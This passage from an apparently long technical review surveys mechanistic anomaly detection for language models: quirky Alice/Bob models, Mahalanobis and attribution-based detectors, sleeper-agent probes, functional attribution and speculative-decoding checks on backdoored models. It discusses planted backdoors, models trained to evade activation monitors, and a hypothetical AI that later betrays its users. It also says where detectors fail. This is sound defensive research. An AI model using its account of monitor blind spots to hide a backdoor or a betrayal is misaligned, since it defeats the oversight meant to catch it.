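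The best layer also differs between models. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a simplified Mahalanobis distance to the change in activations from one layer to the next. It finds the backdoor signal in the middle layers of Llama-3 but in the late layers of Gemma-2. Someone without known anomalies to test on can't tell which layer to use, so the combined scores are the fairer measure.

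### The failure on Llama 3.1 8B

EleutherAI developed its detectors on Mistral and held back Llama 3.1 8B, so Llama is the better test of whether the methods generalise. They mostly didn't. The arithmetic datasets remained easy, but Mahalanobis distance was close to chance or below it on the others.

The averages in the table are not quite comparable, because Llama's includes squaring and Mistral's does not. Llama's also includes NLI, SciQ and hemisphere, on which the model was not properly quirky. EleutherAI found that on each of these three datasets, at least one of Llama's characters did not prefer its own labels to the other's. Without these four datasets, Mahalanobis distance averages 0.948 on Mistral and 0.833 on Llama. The remaining gap comes almost entirely from population and sentiment.

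The failures that count against the detectors are those on Population and Sentiment, because Llama did learn to treat Bob's prompts differently on both. Population is less clear because its labels shift, but Mistral faced the same shift and scored 1.000, so the shift can't be the whole explanation. Sentiment has no such extreme shift, and Mahalanobis distance still scored only 0.541.

EleutherAI found that success depended largely on how far apart the average activations for Alice's and Bob's prompts were. For each layer, the measure of separation is

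S = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / Tr(Σ)

Here μ_Alice and μ_Bob are the two averages over the test prompts, Σ is the covariance matrix of all those prompts, and Tr(Σ) is their total variance. Johnston and colleagues report that no detector did well when S was below 0.01 and that few did badly when it was above 0.1, with SciQ the notable exception. Llama had less separation than Mistral.

The activations can contain the information even when S is low. If the variance were spread evenly over 4,096 directions, S = 0.01 would put the two averages 6.4 standard deviations apart. A classifier using the right direction could separate the groups almost perfectly, but Mahalanobis distance would score only slightly above 0.6, because it also adds up the variation in all the other directions. At S = 0.1, the averages would be about 20 standard deviations apart, and the same detector would score above 0.99. The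 variance in real activations is much less evenly spread, but EleutherAI found roughly this pattern.

Separation can explain a failure only after the fact, because computing it requires knowing which prompts are Bob's. The model's behaviour is a poor predictor of it, since the separation between Alice and Bob in Llama's and Mistral's outputs accounted for only about 9% of the variation in the separation of their activations. Llama was less confident than Mistral on the non-arithmetic datasets and leaned more towards the true answer under Bob, which may partly explain its lower scores. EleutherAI nevertheless considered Llama unambiguously quirky on the datasets where detection was hard, and concluded that a model can develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods do not reliably detect.

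### Other descriptions of the activations

One possible remedy is to represent the activations differently before scoring them. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. If Bob's rule involved features that Alice's answers never use, counting those features should reveal it. EleutherAI took autoencoders trained on the original Llama 3.1 model and counted the features that were active on a test input but never on the trusted data. This method's average AUROC was 0.737, against 0.741 for Mahalanobis distance on raw activations, and the two detectors' scores had a correlation of 0.99 across datasets and layers.

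A normalising flow is a reversible function trained to turn a complicated distribution into a simple one, so it could capture structure that a mean and covariance miss. Scoring inputs by how improbable they were under the flow gave an average of only 0.581, possibly because finetuning or the format of the questions had moved all the activations away from those the flow had learned. Mahalanobis distance on the transformed activations scored 0.737, and its results were nearly the same as on raw activations for every dataset.

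EleutherAI found this agreement somewhat surprising, since the flow should change the distribution greatly. The agreement suggests that the choice of coordinates is not the main problem. However, EleutherAI trained both tools on the base model, not the quirky versions, so the autoencoder's dictionary may have had no feature for a distinction that only finetuning introduced.

Johnston and colleagues also tried a probe modelled on the ones Anthropic used to catch sleeper agents. They trained it to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements and used its output as the anomaly score. It averaged 0.642 on Mistral, far below Anthropic's results. It scored at chance or below on the arithmetic datasets but reached 0.912 on the population dataset and 0.842 on the hemisphere dataset, so a general direction for falsehood sometimes helps.

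### What a high score detects

Bob's rule often gives the right answer, so experimenters can check whether detectors respond to wrong answers or to something else. Johnston and colleagues scored the detectors separately on questions where Alice and Bob agree and questions where they disagree.

| Model and score | Alice and Bob agree | Alice and Bob disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, Mahalanobis (first update) | 0.866 | 0.856 |
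| Mistral, quantum entropy | 0.926 | 0.964 |
| Llama, Mahalanobis | 0.750 | 0.712 |
| Llama, quantum entropy | 0.806 | 0.766 |

The detectors flag Bob's prompts about as well whether his answer is right or wrong. Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to do this, but a detector that responded only to the model's representation of a Bob-like name would produce the same pattern.

An experimenter could separate these explanations by running the detector on the model before finetuning, or on one finetuned with names unrelated to the answers. Neither EleutherAI nor Mallen and colleagues report such a test, but some of their failed finetunes come close to one. Mistral's behaviour on modular addition barely depended on the name, yet Mahalanobis distance and quantum entropy both scored 1.000 on that task. In the 2023 experiments, Bob's rule also had little effect on the models' answers about authors,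 and the detectors still scored between 0.72 and 0.88.

These controls are imperfect because the models had been trained on Bob's labels and may have learned to distinguish the names without using the distinction in their answers. But they show that a detector can achieve a perfect score when there is hardly any anomalous behaviour to detect. A difference in names is not enough for detection, since Llama's prompts for hemisphere and NLI contained the same two groups of names and detection was near chance. The detectors seem to depend on the model having learned to represent the two groups differently. Mistral did this on modular addition without using the name in its answers. On sentiment, Llama's answers did depend on the name, but its activations did not differ enough for the detector to separate the groups.

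EleutherAI also used Mahalanobis distance to detect images altered to fool a classifier, an anomaly that nobody had trained into the model. The AUROC was about 0.8 on an ordinary classifier, depending on the layer, but no better than chance on a classifier trained to resist such attacks.

### EleutherAI's decision and tests on newer models

After the Llama results, EleutherAI announced that it was giving mechanistic anomaly detection lower priority, but might return to it if there were a compelling and significantly new approach. It probably announced this between July 2024, when Llama 3.1 came out, and April 2025, when Johnston and colleagues published the same experiments. Johnston and colleagues are slightly more favourable in their paper, suggesting that such detectors may be useful where the stakes are low.

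These conclusions rest on two small models from 2023 and 2024. Johnston and colleagues suggest that models trained on more text may be harder to monitor in this way, but with only two models they could not tell whether this was a general trend or specific to those two. Later work has tested Mahalanobis distance again, but on different tasks.

Keenan and colleagues used Mahalanobis distance in 2026 as a baseline on backdoored models. When the trigger was a fixed tag in the prompt, it scored 0.943 on Gemma 2 2B and 0.973 on Llama 3.1 8B, the same base model on which it had failed for sentiment. They also trained a Gemma model to respond with abuse whenever a short biography implied that the user was a software engineer. The model did so on 97% of the triggered prompts, but Mahalanobis distance scored only 0.554. With a fixed tag, earlier checkpoints were harder to monitor. After 1,024 training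 examples the scores were 0.779 and 0.790, even though they counted only the triggered prompts on which the backdoor worked.

*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) tested the newest models, but on a different task. It fitted detectors on safe conversations and measured how well they flagged harmful requests, hateful language and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.914 on Qwen3 8B, 0.843 on GPT-oss 20B and 0.901 on Gemma 4 26B, so it can still work on larger or more recent models. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of safe inputs, it caught between 42% and 64% of the unsafe ones on these three models. Across the five larger models, the best detectors based on sparse autoencoders averaged 0.909, compared with 0.893 for Mahalanobis distance, a small advantage close to what EleutherAI found.

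Unsafe text differs from safe text in subject matter, so this test does not show that a detector can recognise an unusual mechanism behind an ordinary-looking prompt. When Chen and colleagues added two kinds of harmless text that were missing from the trusted data, the AUROC of one of their own autoencoder-based detectors fell to between 0.265 and 0.750. On three of the six models it was below 0.5, so the detector tended to rank the harmless inputs as more suspicious than the unsafe ones. Adjusting the scores with a small labelled sample of harmless and unsafe inputs raised the AUROC above 0.96, but that requires examples of the anomalies, which are not available in the basic task.

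## Detectors that test what the output depends on

ARC asks what causes an output, but Neyman objected that activations can be unusual in ways that don't affect it. Activations could also look normal when the output has a different cause. EleutherAI suggested that a quirky model might compute both Alice's answer and Bob's on every prompt and only select one at the end. Its activations might then look much the same whichever name is in the prompt, but changing the ones that carry Alice's answer would affect the output only when the prompt names Alice.

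### Attribution patching

EleutherAI's main attempt to measure this dependence used attribution patching. The quantity of interest is S, the model's score for "Yes" minus its score for "No". To find out how much one attention head contributes to S, an experimenter could replace the head's activation a with its average ā and run the model again. Mistral 7B has 1,024 heads, so this would take 1,024 extra runs per input. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from a single run and its gradients:

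ΔS ≈ (ā − a) · ∂S/∂a

Suppose a head outputs two numbers whose averages are 1 and 0. On a new input they are 3 and 10, and the gradients of S with respect to them are 0.5 and 0. The estimated effect of replacing them with their averages is (1 − 3) × 0.5 + (0 − 10) × 0 = −1. The second number is much further from its average than the first, but it contributes nothing because S doesn't depend on it. If replacing this head changes S by less than 0.2 on nearly all trusted inputs, an effect of −1 stands out.

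The detector then applies Mahalanobis distance or local outlier factor to these effects, so it flags unusual influences on the answer rather than unusual activations.

Attribution-based detectors did not do better overall than detectors that use activations. On Mistral, the best attribution detector averaged 0.852, against 0.871 for Mahalanobis distance on activations. On Llama 3.1 8B, Johnston and colleagues report 0.730 for local outlier factor on attributions and 0.762 for the same score on activations. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* concludes that none of its attribution methods consistently beat baselines that use only activations.

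The clear exception was NLI on Mistral, where Bob goes by whether a sentence contains a word such as "not".

| Detector on NLI, Mistral | Average over single layers | All layers combined |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis | 0.549 | 0.568 |
| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.522 | 0.513 |
| Attribution, Mahalanobis | 0.543 | 0.908 |
| Attribution, local outlier factor | 0.825 | 0.957 |

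All these figures come from Johnston and colleagues except 0.568, which is from EleutherAI's first update. Figures can be fairly compared only within a column, so 0.957 can't be compared with 0.549. Attribution scores higher in either column, and it also beats quantum entropy, which scored 0.814 with the whole test batch available. In the first update, attribution with local outlier factor scored 0.989 on NLI questions where Alice and Bob disagree and 0.930 where they agree, so it was not only detecting wrong answers.

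The sentiment results are harder to interpret. On Mistral, attribution with local outlier factor scored 0.432, worse than guessing. On Llama it scored 0.659, compared with 0.541 for Mahalanobis distance on activations. A variant called probe shift reached 0.741 on Llama. It compares the effect of each replacement on the model's output with its effect on a probe that predicts that output from an earlier layer. EleutherAI took the Llama result as evidence that attribution can work where activations fail, but noted that it usually doesn't.

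The two kinds of detector pick up partly different things. Across Mistral's datasets and layers, the AUROCs of attribution with local outlier factor correlated at 0.60 with those of Mahalanobis distance on activations, whereas the two activation-based detectors correlated at 0.97 with each other. EleutherAI tried two ways of combining attributions and activations, and both did worse than activations alone. Joining the two sets of features before scoring averaged 0.850, and averaging the two anomaly scores gave 0.843. On NLI, the detector with joined features averaged 0.794 over single layers, but fell to 0.468 when its scores were combined across layers. A few layers with very large scores may have dominated the combined score.

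Modular addition gives a rough check on whether attribution tracks the causes of the answer. Mistral's answers on this task barely depended on the name, so a detector that tracks causes should have scored close to 0.5. Attribution scored 0.885 with local outlier factor and 0.815 with Mahalanobis distance, which is below the 1.000 for activations but well above 0.5. Some heads may respond to the name and change S in ways that other heads cancel out.

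EleutherAI may also have measured the wrong components. In a separate experiment, it swapped activations between otherwise identical Alice and Bob prompts and estimated the effect on each connection in the network. This method can't serve as a detector because it requires known anomalies. But EleutherAI found that a connection between the last two MLP layers (the blocks that process each word separately) played a large part in switching between the characters on several datasets. Replacing attention heads could not have revealed that connection.

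Attribution was no more successful on images altered to fool a classifier. Its accuracy on the ordinary classifier varied greatly from layer to layer. On the classifier trained to resist such attacks, it did slightly better than chance at most layers, and activations did not do even that well.

### Why the sleeper-agent probe did not transfer

Another approach is to look for a direction in the activations whose meaning is known in advance. To detect sleeper agents, Anthropic subtracted the activations for one answer to the yes/no question about helpfulness from those for the other, then scored each prompt by how far its activations lay along the resulting direction. The AUROC was 99.3%, although the question and answers contained neither the trigger nor any code. The method found nothing in the base Claude 2 model, so the sleeper-agent training must have created what the probe detected. Johnston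 and colleagues' misconception probe followed this method but averaged only 0.642 on quirky Mistral.

Near the middle of the sleeper agent's network, activations on coding questions seemed to vary most along the direction that marked whether the model would write insecure code. Alice's and Bob's prompts were much less separated on the quirky datasets where detection failed.

The behaviours also differ. A sleeper agent does something harmful, so a question about helpfulness plausibly picks out a related direction, whereas Bob only follows a mistaken rule. Johnston and colleagues trained their probe on misconceptions because these seemed closer to Bob's errors. The probe did hardly better where Alice and Bob disagree (0.639) than where they agree (0.629), so the main problem can't be that Bob's rule sometimes gives the right answer, which should leave a probe for falsehood little to find.

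A probe may predict misbehaviour from activations that the misbehaviour does not depend on. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, tested this by changing activations along the direction of a similar probe. Pushing them one way made the model show the backdoor's behaviour on 41% to 100% of clean prompts, depending on the backdoor. Pushing them the other way on triggered prompts reduced the attack's success by less than 5% for three of the six backdoors and by 44% at most. Most of these backdoors evidently did not depend on that direction. Single features from a sparse autoencoder gave better control, and a classifier using such features from one backdoor detected the triggers of others, though training it requires labelled triggered prompts.

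### Functional attribution

Keenan and colleagues test dependence on the weights instead of the activations. They use influence functions, which measure how much a model's behaviour on two inputs depends on the same weights. If the model handles a new input with its normal mechanism, small weight changes that damage its answers on trusted inputs should also damage its answer on the new input.

The method works as follows:

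1. Start from the trained weights and change them slightly. Each change combines random noise with a small step that improves performance on trusted data and a pull back towards the original weights.
2. Record the loss on each trusted input and on the new input. For the new input, use the answer the original model gave, since nobody knows the correct one.
3. Repeat this many times (1,000 for the language models).
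4. Measure how closely the losses on the new input and on each trusted input move together, and average the results. Flag the input if the average is low.

In symbols, the basic score for an input x is

score(x) = average over trusted z of Cov_w[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w)]

where w stands for the altered weights, ℓ for the loss and ŷ for the model's original answer. In practice Keenan and colleagues mostly use correlation instead of covariance, because the losses on anomalous inputs tend to swing more widely and would distort the covariance.

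Suppose four changes to the weights produce losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on a trusted input. If the same changes produce losses of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6 on a normal new input, the two sets of losses have a correlation of 0.99. If they produce losses of 0.5, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.7 on a triggered input, the correlation with the trusted input's losses is zero, so a linear prediction from those losses does no better than guessing the triggered input's average loss each time.

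The argument for why a hidden mechanism should behave like the triggered input rests on an approximation:

Cov[ℓ(z), ℓ(x)] ≈ ∇ℓ(z)ᵀ (βH + γI)⁻¹ ∇ℓ(x)

The gradients ∇ℓ show which weights each loss is sensitive to. H describes the curvature of the loss on trusted data, and β and γ control how far the weights can move. A small change to the weights greatly increases the trusted loss in "sharp" directions but barely affects it in "flat" ones. A backdoor that used sharp directions would interfere with normal behaviour, and ordinary testing would probably reveal it, so a well-hidden backdoor should use mostly flat directions. If the gradients of trusted inputs lie entirely in sharp directions and those of triggered inputs entirely in flat ones, the right-hand side is zero.

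Real gradients are less neatly divided. Keenan and colleagues measured the division in an image classifier with about 12,500 weights, small enough to calculate H in full. For clean images, 208 directions accounted for 90% of the squared gradient, compared with 1,605 for triggered images. The theory gives a number that must exceed 1 for detection to work, and in this model it was 1.15. The data therefore supports the argument, but only narrowly, and nobody has checked it in a large model. Keenan and colleagues add that the approximation isn't strictly valid for neural networks, which have directions with no curvature, and treat the derivation as geometric intuition.

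### Results on backdoors

For image models, they used BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored classifiers. Its Defense Effectiveness Rating (DER) is

DER = (fall in attack success − fall in clean accuracy + 1) / 2

A defence that changes nothing has a DER of 0.5, and a perfect one has a DER close to 1. If a detector reduces a backdoor's success rate from 98% to 3% but lowers accuracy by 5 percentage points because it rejects some clean images, its DER is (0.95 − 0.05 + 1) / 2 = 0.95.

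With triggers in 5% of the training data, the best online version of functional attribution had an average DER of 0.93 over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence. With triggers in only 0.1% of the data, the averages fell to 0.63 and 0.59, and the lead narrowed. Part of that fall may be due to how DER is calculated, since no defence can score above 0.65 against a backdoor that works only 30% of the time. Keenan and colleagues also chose the threshold that gave each detector its highest DER, which treats the detectors equally but requires images already known to contain the trigger.

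On language models, they compared the method with four detectors that use activations. The first is Mahalanobis distance, and the second is a version of it that rescales the activations beforehand. The third tracks how an input's nearest neighbours change from layer to layer, and the fourth measures how badly an autoencoder reconstructs the activations. The table gives the best of the four in each case.

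| Backdoor | Training examples seen | Best activation-based AUROC | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag, Gemma 2 2B | 1,024 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Fixed tag, Gemma 2 2B | 4,096 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Fixed tag, Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 0.825 | 0.987 |
| Fixed tag, Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| User is a software engineer, Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 | 0.761 | 0.982 |

Models can also be made to evade activation-based detectors. Functional attribution still scored 1.000 on one such model, but Keenan and colleagues did not test their method on a model made to evade it.

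These scores are much better than any obtained from activations on the software-engineer backdoor. However, every triggered prompt produced the same short, abusive sentence, and the evaluation counted only triggered prompts that produced it and normal prompts that didn't, so a filter that searched the output for that sentence would have scored 1.000. Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant for cases where the output looks normal, so the image results are more relevant. In the image tests, a triggered picture gets the same label as genuine pictures of an aeroplane, and the two groups were clearly separate in a plot of one model's correlations.

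The method is also slow. On one H100 graphics processor, it took about 12 seconds per input on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 26 seconds on Llama 3.1 8B. The activation-based detectors took about 0.1 seconds per input on Gemma. Checking a million inputs on Gemma would take one processor about 139 days. On image models, 250 changes to the weights worked nearly as well as 2,000, so it may be possible to speed the method up.

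Keenan and colleagues suggest using a low-compute activation-based monitor to select suspicious inputs and functional attribution to check them. But functional attribution can only check the inputs that the monitor selects. Mahalanobis distance scored 0.554 on the software-engineer backdoor, so a monitor based on it would have to select most of the traffic to catch most of the triggered prompts.

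They also note that the method has several settings to tune, that someone has to choose a threshold, and that nobody knows how performance changes with model size. The mechanism, not just the output, must also be normal on the trusted inputs. Small impurities in the trusted data did limited damage on one image model. When 5% of the trusted images contained the same trigger, the AUROC of the simplest version fell from 0.984 to 0.931.

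### Comparing the model with a clean one

Other recent detectors get a similar signal with much less compute by comparing the suspect model with a clean model. *SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026) uses speculative decoding, a common way to speed up text generation. A small draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the large model accepts or rejects each one. If the draft model gives each possible next token probability q and the large model gives it probability p, the chance of acceptance is the sum of min(p, q) over all possible tokens. When a backdoor fires, the large model's predictions diverge from those of a clean draft model, and acceptance falls.

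On a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, this detector achieved AUROCs between 0.929 and 0.974 for four kinds of backdoor. It needs no extra model computation if the service already uses speculative decoding. Each triggered prompt had a clean twin with the same content, so differences in subject can't explain the result. When set to catch 95% of triggered prompts, the detector also flagged between 3.3% and 9.7% of clean ones. At those rates, a stream of a million inputs with 100 anomalies would produce roughly 33,000 to 97,000 false alarms and 95 true ones.

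The signal depends on how far the output departs from normal. A backdoor that inserted insecure code was still detectable (0.927), but one that subtly promoted a brand in conversations about technology was not (0.572). CleanGen, an older method that checks each token against a separate clean model, scored only 0.66 on the brand-promotion backdoor. In ARC's vault example, the predicted footage is the same whether or not a thief has tampered with the cameras, so comparing outputs would not reveal the tampering.

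Researchers also continue to develop detectors based on the model's internals. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) reports that attention patterns become unusually similar when a trigger is present. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) ranked groups of prompts in eight backdoored models, and the trigger group stood far outside the benign range in every one. But in a model whose trigger was an expression of obsession with Harry Potter, ordinary prompts about Harry Potter also stood out, though they don't activate the backdoor. This would help an auditor search for the trigger, but it would cause false alarms in a detector that has to judge single inputs.

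### Anomalies that nobody inserted

The argument about flat directions applies to backdoors because whoever plants one wants normal behaviour to stay intact. An anomaly that arises by itself may not be separate from normal behaviour. If its mechanism shares weights with normal behaviour, as Lasnier and colleagues' language-switching triggers seem to, it would lie partly in sharp directions. In Matolcsi's example of the AI that later turns on its users, the same planning produces both the trusted answers and the betrayal. The losses might then change together, in which case functional attribution would fail to flag the betrayal.

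The argument also applies to some inputs that are not anomalies in ARC's sense, because "flat" means flat on the trusted data. If that data contains only English, weights that matter only for Portuguese would also lie in flat directions, and a harmless Portuguese prompt might look like one that contains the backdoor trigger.

Keenan and colleagues' test on unfamiliar images supports the same conclusion. On a model trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, a version of their method separated familiar images from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of 0.865 when the two sets were similar and 0.904 when they were very different. The best simple baseline, which uses distances to neighbouring activations, scored 0.906 and 0.930. Keenan and colleagues count their method's results as evidence that it works beyond backdoors, but the test doesn't show whether the flagged images involved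 a different mechanism or were just new.

Tests on images altered to fool a classifier provide better evidence, because the classifier contained no planted behaviour and the changes to the images are tiny. An offline version of functional attribution detected four kinds of attack with AUROCs between 0.880 and 0.982. EleutherAI scored about 0.8 with an online, activation-based detector on a different classifier, so the results are not directly comparable. Keenan and colleagues report no result for a classifier trained to resist such attacks, which was the harder case in EleutherAI's test.

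Influence functions have also had some success on language models without backdoors. In *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions*, Quinzan, Munir and colleagues (2026) tried to detect prompts that lead a coding model to write insecure code. They estimated how much the model's weights would shift if it trained on its own response, and compared these shifts for a batch of prompts with those for a benign reference set. On three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, the AUROC was as high as 0.98 when a moderate or large share of the batch was malicious. However, the method scores whole batches, so it can't identify which prompt is responsible. It also measures only the size of the shift, not whether the response depends on the same weights as trusted responses, so code that is unusual for harmless reasons could also score highly.

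Quirky models would be a good test of functional attribution, since Alice and Bob both answer "True" or "False" and the output alone doesn't show which mechanism produced it. Keenan and colleagues tested it only on addition. Their method separated the two characters perfectly, but it had access to the whole test batch, and the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones. Mahalanobis distance had already scored 1.000 on addition without either advantage. Keenan and colleagues did not test sentiment or population on Llama 3.1 8B, where the model was quirky and the activation-based detectors failed.
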